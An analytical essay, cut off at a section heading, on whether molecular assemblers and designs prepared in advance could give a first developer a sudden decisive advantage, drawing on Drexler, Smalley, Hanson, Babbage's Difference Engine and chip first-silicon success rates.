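# Molecular assemblers, designs prepared in advance, and the idea of a sudden jump in power

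## The assembler and the argument for a sudden jump

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine that would build things by guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. It would follow a program, pressing small reactive molecules one after another against chosen spots on a growing structure. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer then affiliated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. He expected them to make more assemblers, transform manufacturing and medicine, and open the solar system to settlement.

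In the book's eleventh chapter, "Engines of Destruction", Drexler concluded that the group that built the first assembler could gain decisive force almost overnight. It could have a stock of advanced designs, finished in detail before any tool existed to make them, and start building from them at once. The argument moves from chemistry to engineering, industry and the rivalry between states, and a reader may well accept some steps and reject others.

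### Positioning molecules instead of mixing them

Chemists ordinarily make a new molecule by mixing reactants in a liquid or gas, where heat makes the molecules collide at random and in every orientation. Because chemists cannot position individual molecules, they rely on some sites reacting more readily than others to get the product they want. This works very well for making trillions of copies of a small molecule, but much less well for a large structure in which thousands of similar sites must each receive a different part. A random collision is as likely at one of those sites as at another.

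Mechanosynthesis positions molecules mechanically instead of letting them tumble in solution. Drexler described it briefly in an exchange of letters with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* for the American Chemical Society's news weekly. Conveyors and positioning devices bring the reactants together, so where a reaction happens depends on where the machine puts the molecule rather than on differences in reactivity. Drexler also calls this machine-phase chemistry, to distinguish it from chemistry in solution.

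A diagram printed with the letters shows a single step, in which a tool deposits carbon on a workpiece. The tool carries a vinylidenecarbene, a small and very reactive carbon group, towards a strained double bond on the workpiece. The group follows a path with no energy barrier and inserts itself at the bond. The carbon is now bonded to both the workpiece and the tool, so the tool has to be detached. It twists through ninety degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds that make up a double bond (the pi bond), and then pulls away, which breaks the other (the sigma bond). The tool's motion thus determines where the reaction happens and supplies energy for breaking bonds. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle make the point about energy general, saying that an assembler would use physical force to provide any energy a reaction needed, especially where the reaction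 would not run by itself.

Drexler argues from transition-state theory, the standard account of how fast reactions go, that with suitably chosen reactants a machine could perform millions of synthetic steps per second, as reliably as a computer switches digits. Positioning the molecules would also prevent most side reactions, since molecules that ought not to react would never meet. A moving part a million times smaller also has only a millionth of the distance to travel, so at the same speed it completes its cycle a million times as often. A factory made of such parts would produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery.

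Popular accounts often have assemblers building "atom by atom", a phrase Drexler regards as technically inaccurate, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation that looked into the subject. He proposes positioning reactive molecules, whose own bonds hold their atoms together. He claimed that one kind of machine could make a very wide range of products by changing its program rather than its tools, but *Engines of Creation* concedes that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". The term "universal assembler" occurs in that book only in a section heading, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, and never in *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book.

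### One machine for products and copies

An assembler would itself be an atomically precise structure. If it can build a wide enough range of things to include its own parts, then the instructions for a second assembler are just another program, like the instructions for a computer or an engine. Living cells already work this way. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that string amino acids together into proteins, make many proteins, including those of new ribosomes. Drexler cites biology as proof that heat and quantum uncertainty do not prevent nanomachines from building nanomachines. A metal lathe can cut many of the parts of another lathe, but it cannot make the motor, and it needs a machinist.

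In popular imagination, the assembler was a microscopic, free-moving device that would copy itself from the chemicals around it. This idea gave rise to the fear of "grey goo", runaway replicators that consume everything in reach. Drexler's later proposals centre instead on the nanofactory, an enclosed factory, desktop-sized or larger, in which fixed molecular machines make large products. Computers control the factory and conveyors carry the parts. The smallest devices join molecules by mechanosynthesis, and larger ones assemble the resulting parts in stages until the product is big enough to hold. Drexler said in the 2003 exchange that such a factory would contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of roaming robots. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called systems that do not replicate themselves a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture with molecules. He was summarising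 "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix.

The change from free-moving assemblers to nanofactories matters less to the argument for a sudden jump in power than one might expect. A nanofactory would not replicate on its own, but Drexler lists more nanofactories among the things it could build. An owner could use the first factory to build a second, then use both to build two more, so capacity would still grow by doubling. The doubling time would depend on how long a factory takes to build another factory, instead of how long an assembler takes to copy itself.

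### What Drexler and Smalley disputed

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, thought the idea was impossible. His opinion carried weight because he had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes and was a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. He made his case in lectures and then in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, an article in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American that put his objections in a form general readers could follow. Hal Finney (2001), who posted long excerpts to a mailing list, found nothing in it that was new to people familiar with Smalley's criticisms.

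Smalley wrote that the electrons that bond an atom in place respond to the exact position of every other atom nearby, so a machine that inserts one atom must also control all its neighbours. He supposed that it would need an extra arm for each neighbour. The reaction happens in a region about one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) on a side, and the arms are made of atoms, so there is no room for them all. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem is that the atom being moved will bond to the arm that carries it, and often will not come off in the right place.

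Drexler replied, in a 2001 rebuttal with colleagues and in open letters in 2003, that his proposals contained no such fingers. He argued that bonds hold the atoms in a molecule together, so the machine only has to bring the molecule to the right place, and that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry confined to water cannot produce a crystal of silicon, steel, or nearly any other key material of modern industry. If the assembler was to work without water, he said, Drexler had to explain a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries. Smalley also asked how the machine would detect its errors and replace its damaged tools.

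Drexler replied by moving the discussion from enzymes to factories. He argued that groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could reproduce the effects that solvents and catalysts have in solution. Errors and breakdowns, in his view, were problems for systems engineering, which has long used computers and spare capacity to deal with them. If one set of conditions gave the wrong product, he argued, the designer would pick different conditions or a different product.

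In his last letter, Smalley granted that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would get a reaction, but he denied that it would usually be the desired one, because the reactants have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions while the arm controls only a few. He had found no convincing argument in any of Drexler's writings that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. The length of that list was the central disagreement. Drexler offered theoretical analysis and parallels from known chemistry, but he had no working device. Smalley gave a general reason for doubt without calculating, in these letters, how short the list must be. The exchange ended without agreement, with Smalley charging that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children". The physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, have also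 criticised Drexler's work. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that his critics had misunderstood it.

If Smalley was right, there will never be a first assembler for anyone to own. Drexler had raised a separate question in 1986, which was what would follow if assemblers could be built.

### Drexler's argument

A technical breakthrough usually takes years to reach military use. Engineers build a prototype, find its faults and design a version fit for production. Manufacturers then have to build factories, train workers and line up suppliers before an army has the technology in quantity, and rivals can use those years to respond.

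Drexler thought that assemblers would remove most of this delay. They would multiply in days, so there would soon be many of them. They could make almost anything, so their owner could turn all this new capacity to any product without building special plant for it. Their parts would also be standard, because they would build with atoms. An engineer designing for an ordinary future factory has to guess what materials and components it will have, but one designing for an assembler already knows the parts, since all carbon atoms of a given isotope are identical and will remain so. Designers can therefore work far ahead of the tools, and when the tools arrive, their designs can suddenly be built.

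Drexler called the organisation or government that first develops assemblers the "leading force" and suggested tactics by which it might keep its lead. He continued to discuss strategy when he moved to nanofactories. In the letters that Baum introduced, he likened theoretical work on molecular manufacturing to the calculations on nuclear chain reactions that preceded the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. He also wrote that a country that failed to develop the technology in a competitive world would in effect have disarmed unilaterally. In 2004 he complained that the alarm over grey goo had drawn attention away from serious issues, including strategic competition.

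The strongest form of the claim is called the "two-week revolution", which the computer scientist Ted Kaehler discussed in 1996. It holds that the first working assembler would transform the world within about two weeks, because the designs would already be finished and would only need to be built.

### The six premises

Drexler did not number the steps of his reasoning. Set out in order, it needs six premises.

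1. Products can be designed before the tools exist. Engineers must be able to work out a machine in detail, down to the arrangement of its molecules, from known physics and computer models alone. The finished designs then make up the stock that the leading force holds on the day its first assembler works.

2. The designs work with little testing. Nobody can try out a product that nobody can yet make. If the first copies fail, and the engineers need many rounds of building and correction, the waiting that design-ahead was meant to save comes back after the breakthrough.

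3. Replication quickly turns one device into large capacity. A single microscopic assembler makes microscopic amounts. It becomes an industry only by doubling, and although ten doublings multiply capacity about a thousandfold and thirty about a billionfold, the length of each doubling decides whether this takes weeks or decades.

4. The first assembler arrives suddenly and needs no outside suppliers. A long run of half-capable machines before it would spread the change over years and put rivals on notice. The owner must also be able to run and multiply the device on common materials and energy, without waiting for parts or instruments from firms that others control.

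5. Rivals cannot match it in time. They may do the research themselves, steal the plans, hire people who know how the thing works or seize a specimen. By whatever route they come, they must arrive too late to interfere.

6. The products give control over others. Goods in abundance are not yet power over anyone. The leading force must be able to turn what it makes into the ability to defeat or disarm other states, or to make them comply, even though those states keep the weapons and the populations they had the day before.

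Most of these are matters of degree, so an economist will want to treat them as quantities. Designs that needed a month of correction would slow the leading force but not necessarily stop it, and a lead of three years is worth more than a lead of three weeks.

### Hanson's economic version

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* (2006), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took no side on whether assemblers are feasible. He held that mild outcomes are more likely than radical ones, but that the radical ones deserve study because they would change more. He therefore started with the mildest case and added one assumption at a time until he reached the radical one.

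In his first scenario, manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This yields new products, such as smaller computers and sensors, but perhaps nothing more dramatic. In the second, general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones, much as general-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors. The specialised devices were faster and used less energy, but mass production made computers cheap, and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General-purpose plants would also have to win on price and ease of programming. In the third scenario, small plants of this kind, in or near people's homes, dominate manufacturing. This requires almost complete automation, including the diagnosis and repair of faults, and nearly eliminates transport and labour costs. In the fourth, the plants are so fast and cheap that they mostly stand idle, as home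 computers do. Capital then costs very little, and the fixed costs of design, marketing and regulation usually make up most of the price, as with software and music.

The fifth scenario is the only one in which a plant can copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson thinks that the first company or armed force to take this step could suddenly make things far more cheaply than its rivals, and that such an abrupt advantage would be destabilising. He says the size of the advantage depends on costs just before the breakthrough, while its suddenness depends on how long a plant takes to reproduce itself, how far ahead the first successful group is in development, and whether product designs that exploit the lower cost are available.

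Suppose a self-copying plant can make a vehicle for 100 dollars. If the best existing factories make it for 10,000 dollars, the plant's owner can build a hundred vehicles for what a rival spends on one. If cheap automated plants have already cut the cost to 200 dollars, the same invention gives its owner only a two-to-one advantage. Hanson describes self-reproduction as one possible route to the idle, nearly free plants of his fourth scenario, so the world might reach them by another route first. A self-copying plant that appeared after that would give its owner a much smaller advantage.

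Hanson's three conditions for suddenness correspond closely to Drexler's premises about replication, rivals and the stock of designs. He adds prior cost, which makes the size of the jump depend on the state of industry at the time as well as on the assembler. He says little about the last premise. He speaks of a cost advantage, and adds only that self-reproducing weapons might be a concern if they were small enough and reproduced fast enough.

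### Exploitation time against lead time

Most of these quantities bear on a single comparison. Exploitation time is the time the first group needs to turn a working assembler into usable power. It covers the growth of capacity from one device to an industry, the correction of designs that do not work at first, the manufacture of the products in quantity, and their deployment by people who know how to use them. Lead time is the calendar time between the first group reaching the capability and the next group reaching it. If E stands for exploitation time and L for lead time, a sudden jump to dominance requires that

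E < L.

E and L are both measured from the day the first assembler works. Fast replication shortens E, as does design-ahead, because the engineering is already done. The need for testing and any parts the owner must order from outside lengthen it. L depends on how far behind the rivals were on that day and how quickly they can close the gap through their own research or by copying.

Whether a lead is long enough depends on how quickly the leading group can exploit its assembler. Six months is ample for a group that needs two weeks, and far too short for one that needs three years. In the first case, the leader has the products for more than five months before anyone else has even an assembler. In the second, it is still multiplying its machines and correcting its designs when a rival's first assembler starts to work. If the rival also needs three years, the leader will still have usable power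 six months sooner, but for the two and a half years before then it will have faced a competitor with assemblers and every reason to hurry.

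## Designing machines before they can be built

Design-ahead is the practice of designing products in detail before the tools to make them exist. Drexler's leading force would depend on design-ahead for its stock of designs. Engineers have already published many drawings, calculations and computer models of molecular machines. Most of this work is meant to show that a machine is possible, which takes far less detail than a factory would need to make one.

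### Forecasts, feasibility studies and production designs

Drexler's designs describe machines that physical law allows, but people sometimes read them as forecasts of what someone will build and when. Physical law tells us almost nothing about the date, which also depends on money, politics and luck. Hanson insisted on this distinction in a 2013 Overcoming Bias post, *My Critique Of Drexler*. He admired *Nanosystems* and thought that little in it was likely to be very wrong, but he pointed out that its conclusions are consistent with technology growing at its present rate for another few centuries before it reaches the limits Drexler described.

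Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering, and its purpose is to establish the least that a future technology could do. The engineer relies only on well-tested science, picks a simple design and leaves wide safety margins, so that the conclusion holds despite errors in the estimates. If a strut is designed to carry five times its load, it will still hold even if its strength was overestimated by a factor of four. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his favourite precedent, the space rocket. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure fairly well. Those who studied the matter were confident that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit, without having to choose an alloy or design a valve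 first.

The method's supporters accept that it has limits. *Theoretical Applied Science*, named after Drexler's other term for exploratory engineering, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new. It also excludes breakthroughs in weather forecasting because they would need new scientific discoveries.

A production design is complete enough to manufacture from. For an ordinary machine, it gives every part's dimensions, material and tolerance, and the order of assembly. For an assembler, it would also have to specify the sequence of reactions that builds each part and the tool motions that carry them out. A sudden jump in power would require production designs, but most published work on molecular machines is exploratory engineering.

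In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle distinguish three senses in which a design can be "buildable". In the broadest, it breaks no physical law and someone with the right tools could build it. In a narrower sense, foreseeable extensions of current technology would be enough to build it. In the narrowest, a laboratory could build it today. They advise assembler designers to aim for what foreseeable extensions would allow and not to worry about what laboratories can build today. That is sensible advice for people trying to develop an assembler, but the leading force needs products that its particular assembler can build at once. Its designs must therefore be buildable in the narrowest sense, by a machine that the designers have never seen.

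### Drexler's reasons for optimism

In the third chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler separates scientific discovery from engineering. Nobody can predict what a discovery will be, since knowing it would mean having already made it. But he argues that engineers can design molecular machines before anyone can build them, because engineers work mostly with laws that scientists have tested, and the laws governing ordinary molecules are among the best tested. His other reason is that identical atoms give designers standard parts, whereas steel varies from batch to batch.

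Designers know the quantum equations but cannot solve them exactly for a large molecule, so they use approximations and have to find out how good these are. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle propose checking modeling software against structures chemists can already make, then applying it to structures they cannot. This works best when the new structure resembles the tested ones.

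Drexler also had a plan for reaching tools that do not exist. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his distinction, taken from computer science, between two ways of searching. In forward chaining, a researcher takes whatever step looks promising now. Much of science works this way, advancing steadily without a particular destination. In backward chaining, an engineer starts by describing the goal, looks for situations one step short of it, and repeats this until the chain reaches something a laboratory can do today. Engineers routinely do this with existing parts, but Drexler wrote that for molecular manufacturing the links would have to be whole intermediate technologies.

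The last chapter of Drexler's *Nanosystems* describes such a chain. It works backward from large systems that build diamond-like materials to smaller, simpler ones that still keep an inert space inside for reactive chemistry, and then to softer machines that work in solution. The earliest stage uses molecular building blocks that either find their places through random thermal motion or go where a positioning device puts them. Merkle compares the intermediate machines to base camps on a mountain, where the highest camp has to be close enough to the summit for the final climb but much easier to reach than the summit itself.

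Backward chaining gives the designer of an assembler a path to follow, but it is less useful to the designer of the products, who needs to know how the finished assembler will behave. Designers would learn some of this from the intermediate machines as they came into use, so they might refine their product designs over several years as the tools improved, and finish them only shortly before the first assembler was built.

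### Babbage's second Difference Engine

Between 1847 and 1849, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator for producing mathematical tables by repeated addition, but he never tried to build it. The Science Museum in London began working from his drawings to build the machine in 1985, under its curator of computing, Doron Swade. On 29 November 1991 the calculating section completed its first full-scale calculation, the first hundred values in a table of powers of seven. The museum added the printing apparatus in 2002, and the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* reports that the complete 8,000-part machine works as Babbage intended.

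A complicated design thus worked when it was built more than a century later. But the museum could not simply send the drawings to a workshop. Swade (1996) explains in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2* that the twenty main drawings show the shape, nominal size and purpose of the parts but give no materials, manufacturing methods, precision or finish. Some parts have different sizes in different views. Engineers had to produce about fifty new drawings for the calculating section's 4,000 parts, which took about six months.

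Swade's *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* also describes mistakes in the drawings. The worst was in the carry mechanism, which passes a one to the next wheel when a column overflows. Babbage's engine adds all the digits first, and each wheel that overflows sets a spring-loaded warning device. In the second half of the cycle, a rotating arm advances the neighbour of every wheel whose warning is set. As Babbage drew it, the figure wheels turned in the wrong direction and the mechanism could not work. Allan Bromley of the University of Sydney solved the problem by mirroring the faulty parts and changing their orientation. Babbage also provided no way to lock the figure wheels after an operator had set the starting numbers, so setting up the machine corrupted those numbers. The museum designed locks, omitted one redundant assembly and added a four-to-one gear so that a person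 could turn the handle.

Assembly took from November 1990 to May 1991, and for months afterwards the engine kept jamming for no obvious reason. The team had to adjust parts by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism, although they had expected parts from computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable.

Swade concludes that Babbage's drawings were sound in logic and principle but incomplete as engineering. This is encouraging for design-ahead, and some of the trouble might not recur with an assembler. Parts with every atom in its intended place would be interchangeable, so they wouldn't need filing to fit. Modern simulation would very probably have caught the wheels that turned the wrong way. But the museum needed about two years to get from ordering the new drawings to the first full calculation. A leading force with designs as incomplete as Babbage's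 would face similar work after its assembler ran.

Babbage had also already seen how precisely his workshop could make parts, an advantage that the designer of a molecular machine lacks. His engineer, Joseph Clement, had made about 12,000 parts for an earlier engine and in 1832 had assembled some 2,000 of them into a section that still works. Measurements of surviving parts show that Clement could repeat a dimension to within two thousandths of an inch.

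Long-range designers can also settle on the wrong kind of machine. Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a programmable computer, entirely with gears and levers. In 1878 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science declined to recommend building it, partly because the design was incomplete and nobody could estimate the cost. Freitas and Merkle argue in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that telegraph relays, which were common by the 1850s, would have been a much easier way to build such a computer. Konrad Zuse used relays in his 1941 computer. Designs drawn up decades before the first assembler could likewise include excellent solutions that its owners would no longer choose.

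### Chips designed for an unfinished process

Chip companies routinely practise design-ahead. Designers start work on a new generation of chips while engineers are still developing the new manufacturing process it needs. Otherwise an expensive plant would stand idle until the designs were ready.

Designers need to know what the factory's machines will produce, as well as the laws of physics. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the American nanotechnology programme, gives the example of a transistor whose gate, the part that switches it on and off, is 40 nanometres long. The length may vary by only a few nanometres, because small changes in it strongly affect how the transistor behaves, and millions of transistors have to behave almost alike.

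The manufacturer supplies this information in a process design kit, a set of files containing layout rules and mathematical models of the transistors. Early versions are based partly on simulation and on experience with the previous process. Engineers then make test wafers with simple structures, measure how these perform and correct the models. Designers rerun their simulations with each new version of the kit and change the circuits that no longer work. The kit also includes models of unusually fast and slow transistors, so that designers can check that the chip will tolerate normal variation. This safety margin also depends on measurements, because engineers have to find out how much the transistors vary.

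Chip design shows that companies can finish designing very complex products before a process is ready for mass production. However, the new process is usually similar to one already in use, and test wafers arrive while the design is still changing. The owner of a series of steadily improving molecular machines could work in much the same way. A group designing for an assembler with no close predecessor would have no equivalent of test wafers, and better design software, including AI tools, could not provide measurements of a machine that did not exist.

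### The designs that exist

Designs for single components are the most finished. *Nanosystems* analyses bearings, gears, cams, pumps, motors and mechanical logic, and specifies some of the bearings in molecular detail. Harvey Mudd College Magazine's *From Science Fiction to Medical Reality* describes a hydrocarbon bearing about four nanometres across, in which an inner ring turns inside a sleeve. Each of its 1,120 carbon and hydrogen atoms has a specified place. In 2017, Freitas was still working out how to manufacture the bearing. As the National Research Council observed, a model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

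Designs for whole assemblers leave more details unresolved. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* summarises the "minimal" system that Drexler proposed in 1992, which has about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms in a volume 100 nanometres on a side. It floats in a liquid containing its raw materials and gets both power and instructions from pressure pulses sent through that liquid. Drexler specified the manipulator, the helium-filled interior and the disposal of waste, but not how to detach a finished copy without disturbing the parent's interior. The same book describes a later proposal by Merkle and Freitas that is more specific about its chemistry. Their assembler takes in acetylene dissolved in octane and uses two manipulators to build structures of diamond and other stiff hydrocarbons, including copies of itself.

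Even after making this proposal, the two men wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* in 2004 that they had seen no complete assembler design. They said *Nanosystems* offered several feasible solutions to every fundamental problem without choosing among them. They believed that a coordinated team could produce a complete design with some years of work, and that a dozen of the right people would be enough to begin. Merkle had earlier listed fourteen things that a serious proposal should specify, including the computer, the reactions at the tool's tip, the power supply and the barrier between the machine and its surroundings.

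Most nanofactory designs assume that someone else will provide a working assembler. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, assumes a working "fabricator", a tiny programmable device that can build objects as complex as itself, and concentrates on how to combine enormous numbers of them. Each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres wide. Machinery joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, then repeats the process with the larger blocks. After nineteen doublings, the block is about 10.5 centimetres wide. Phoenix works out the joints between blocks, the cooling, the control system and the spare capacity. He also says that no complete fabricator design existed, or even a complete set of parameters for one. He could calculate a minimum time for building a large factory from a single fabricator, but had no reliable way to estimate how much time debugging and redesign would add.

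The best-known designs are Freitas's medical robots. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell in the form of a sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. It would hold gas at a thousand atmospheres and deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural cell. It would have 18 billion structural atoms, while the microbivore, a larger device for destroying microbes in the blood, would have 610 billion. *Microbivores* (Freitas, 2001) calls that design a "theoretical nanorobot scaling study". Such a study derives a device's size, power and performance from physical limits, but it does not supply a position for each of the 610 billion atoms or a procedure for putting them there.

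Freitas and Merkle also led the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort with the long-term goal of designing and eventually building a working nanofactory. The Collaboration now describes that goal in the past tense. A secret programme might have better designs, but the published ones would not let the owner of a first assembler begin production the same day.

### Reactions and error rates that nobody knows yet

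More designers could fill many of these gaps. A harder problem is that a usable design must fit a particular assembler's reactions and error rates, which will be uncertain until the assembler runs. The National Research Council concluded in 2006 that theorists could calculate such quantities but nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates and speeds that real systems would attain. It therefore doubted any confident prediction about how complex or perfect the products could be.

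Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate about one error in 100 million operations, while he expected mature systems to make one in a million billion. If each atom takes one operation, a copy of the minimal assembler, which has 20 million atoms, would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about four copies in five would be flawless. A respirocyte built at the same error rate would contain about 180 errors. At the mature rate, only one respirocyte in roughly 55,000 would contain any. A designer who expected the mature rate could leave out most of the spare parts, while one who expected the early rate would have to decide which parts to duplicate. That decision would depend on whether an error typically weakens a wall or jams a bearing. Phoenix includes nine fabricators in his factory design wherever eight are needed, chiefly as insurance against radiation damage. He still assumes that the chemistry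 itself is highly reliable, because early machines would have difficulty detecting their own mistakes.

The reactions the first assembler can carry out could matter even more, because nearly all the detailed designs use diamond or similar materials. If the first assembler were one of the softer, solution-based machines in Drexler's backward chain, it could not build those designs, and its owner would have to design other products or use it to develop a better assembler.

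Supporters reply that designers can avoid depending on details. Freitas and Merkle recommend choosing designs for which many similar designs would also work, so that a small change in the chemistry requires only a small change in the design. Phoenix mostly avoids mechanical features smaller than about one nanometre. A part is then just a shape to fill with diamond, which takes only a few dependable reactions. This sacrifices some performance, but a leading force would only need a product much better than its rivals had, and a crude diamond structure might well qualify.

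I think this reply succeeds for simple, repetitive products and gets weaker as the number of subsystems grows.

Suppose a product has ten subsystems, with five candidate designs for each, and every candidate has an independent one-in-two chance of working. The chance that every subsystem has at least one working candidate is about 73 per cent. If the designers have to pick one candidate for each subsystem in advance, the chance that all ten work is one in 1,024. Having many candidates is therefore good evidence that the product is possible, but poor evidence that the version designed in advance will work.

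If the subsystems were modular enough to swap, the leading force could keep all fifty candidates and test them separately once it had an assembler. It could also leave dimensions and spare capacity adjustable, measure the assembler's reactions and errors, and have software generate the final building instructions. This would be much faster than designing from nothing, but the measurements and tests would add to exploitation time because they could begin only after the assembler worked.

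## Whether untested designs would work when first built

The two-week revolution, the subject of Kaehler's chapter in *Nanotechnology: Molecular Speculations on Global Abundance* (MIT Press, 1996), would leave almost no time for tests of that kind. Engineers would send thousands of simulated designs to the first assemblers, and the pace of change would then depend on how fast the machines could build.

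Kaehler raised two difficulties. The first was the lack of a learning curve, the improvement that comes with experience of production. An aircraft maker's hundredth airliner takes far less labour than its first because the workers have learned what goes wrong. The owner of the first assembler would have no such experience with any of its products. The second difficulty was bugs, which are mistakes in the design itself. Programs are full of them even though computers do exactly what their programs specify, so perfect control over where each molecule goes would not remove them.

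The counterargument is that engineers could get much of this experience from simulation. They could run a simulated pump until it failed, correct the design and run it again, years before anyone could build one. This requires good design tools, which Kaehler called for. But even a good simulator would miss mistakes that its model of chemistry and wear couldn't reveal.

The leading force would not need every design to work, either. If it had 3,000 designs, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 95 per cent. But the force could not choose which one, and a working water pump would be of little use if its plan required aircraft.

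### Faults that stay hidden

*Nanosystems* treats a part as broken if a single atom is out of place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, called this seemingly cautious assumption "vastly optimistic" in a mailing-list message that Finney quotes. He objected that a damaged part might keep running instead of stopping, and make slightly wrong molecules that would then damage other parts of the system. He expected design mistakes to be a nightmare to find, and radiation damage to be worse.

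He returned to the point in 2008, writing that Drexler's assumptions were properly conservative everywhere he could see except in debugging. Drexler assumes that a failed component fails visibly, immediately, and without side effects. If all three hold, an engineer only has to find the part that stopped and replace it.

Suppose a damaged tool attaches the wrong chemical group once in every ten thousand operations. Some of its output goes into the tools of a second machine, which works slightly less well and helps build a third. When part of the third machine jams, the original fault is two machines back, and the jammed part itself may have no defect. Engineers would have to trace the fault through the machines' history, and they might not be able to see the atoms inside a finished solid block without taking it apart.

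Finney thought the criticism was not quite right, because Drexler was showing what could be achieved even if one misplaced atom counted as a breakdown. This is a fair defence of Drexler's estimate of how often parts break, since many parts with a misplaced atom would still work, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about what the broken parts do in the meantime.

Designers could limit the damage by testing parts before installing them, or by having two machines make the same part and comparing the results. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle also advise minimizing the effect of a faulty copy on the machines that still work. They think this is easier with separate self-copying assemblers than with a factory, where one failure can affect everything downstream. The move to nanofactories therefore made hidden faults somewhat harder to contain.

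### How often new chips work

A computer chip is probably the ordinary product closest to what Drexler had in mind. It can have billions of parts, and engineers simulate it at length before making it. The industry calls it first-silicon success when the first version is good enough for production. Otherwise the company corrects the design and pays for another version, known as a spin.

Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of survey respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. The overwhelming majority needed several rounds of manufacturing. The rate had been around 30 per cent for years and had dropped to 24 per cent in the survey before the 2024 one, according to Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success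 Plummets*. Siemens EDA sells software for designing and checking chips.

The 2026 figure comes from a fairly small group. Siemens EDA's summary of the results, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports 320 participants on custom-chip projects, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many participants work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. The company recruited participants in the same way in 2024 and 2026 but differently before that, so the fall from 14.4 per cent is more trustworthy than the comparison with 30. A lack of checking does not explain the low figure, since verification takes up about half of project time.

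The reported causes include logic errors and problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can fail even when every block in it is correct. The blocks pass their tests and the software starts up on an emulated chip, but under real operating conditions the parts affect one another in ways nobody had written down. A different team may have checked each side of the interaction.

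This makes the two-week revolution less likely, though the comparison is imperfect in both directions. Chip designers have test wafers, which designers working before the first assembler would lack. But a chip that needs a second version is rarely useless. It often runs well enough for engineers to find the remaining faults, and a leading force in a hurry could tolerate flaws that no company would accept in a product. When chip companies decide how much to spend on checking, they also know they can order another version. Many of the assembler's products would be simpler than a processor. A structural panel might repeat one small block a billion times, although anything that had to steer itself or respond to an opponent would also need a computer and software.

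### A machine with a hundred subsystems

Suppose a product has n subsystems, all of which must work, and that each works first time with probability p, independently of the others. The whole product then works first time with probability

p^n.

If a design has 100 subsystems, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 subsystems, it is about one in 23,000. Even if 3,000 independent designs of that size were sent to the assemblers at once, the chance that at least one would work is only about 12 per cent.

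The chip figures show how sensitive the result is to p. If a chip had 100 independent blocks, a 14.4 per cent success rate would mean that each block was right about 98 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per block, the chip's success rate would be about 5 per cent. Real chips also fail at the connections between blocks. If the product with 100 subsystems had 200 connections, each 99.5 per cent likely to be right, its chance of working first time would fall from 37 per cent to 13 per cent.

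Freitas and Merkle write in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that even the earliest assembler should have at least a 99 per cent chance of copying itself successfully in each cycle. To meet that standard, an assembler with 100 subsystems would need each one to fail no more than about once in 10,000 cycles.

Redundancy can make a product reliable when failures are independent. If the designer includes two copies of every subsystem, and either copy is enough, a subsystem fails only when both copies do. A one-in-100 chance of failure becomes one in 10,000, and the chance that a product needing 100 subsystems works rises from 37 per cent to 99. This would protect well against misplaced atoms and radiation, which damage copies at random.

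A design mistake, however, is present in both copies. Suppose half of the 1 per cent failure rate comes from random damage and half from mistakes in the design. Duplicating everything then raises the chance of success only to about 60 per cent. To do better, the designer would need a second subsystem built on a different principle, and would have to hope that the same misunderstanding had not affected both designs.

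Fast manufacturing also lets a machine replace its parts as they fail. A study in the archives of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, examines systems that carry their own manufacturing equipment and rebuild failed subsystems on board. In one example, where subsystems last a year on average, the whole system lasts about 11 years if a replacement takes 100 hours to build and install, and more than a thousand years if it takes one hour. But this too assumes that the part was well designed, since an exact replacement for a badly designed part will fail in the same way.

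### How often designed proteins work

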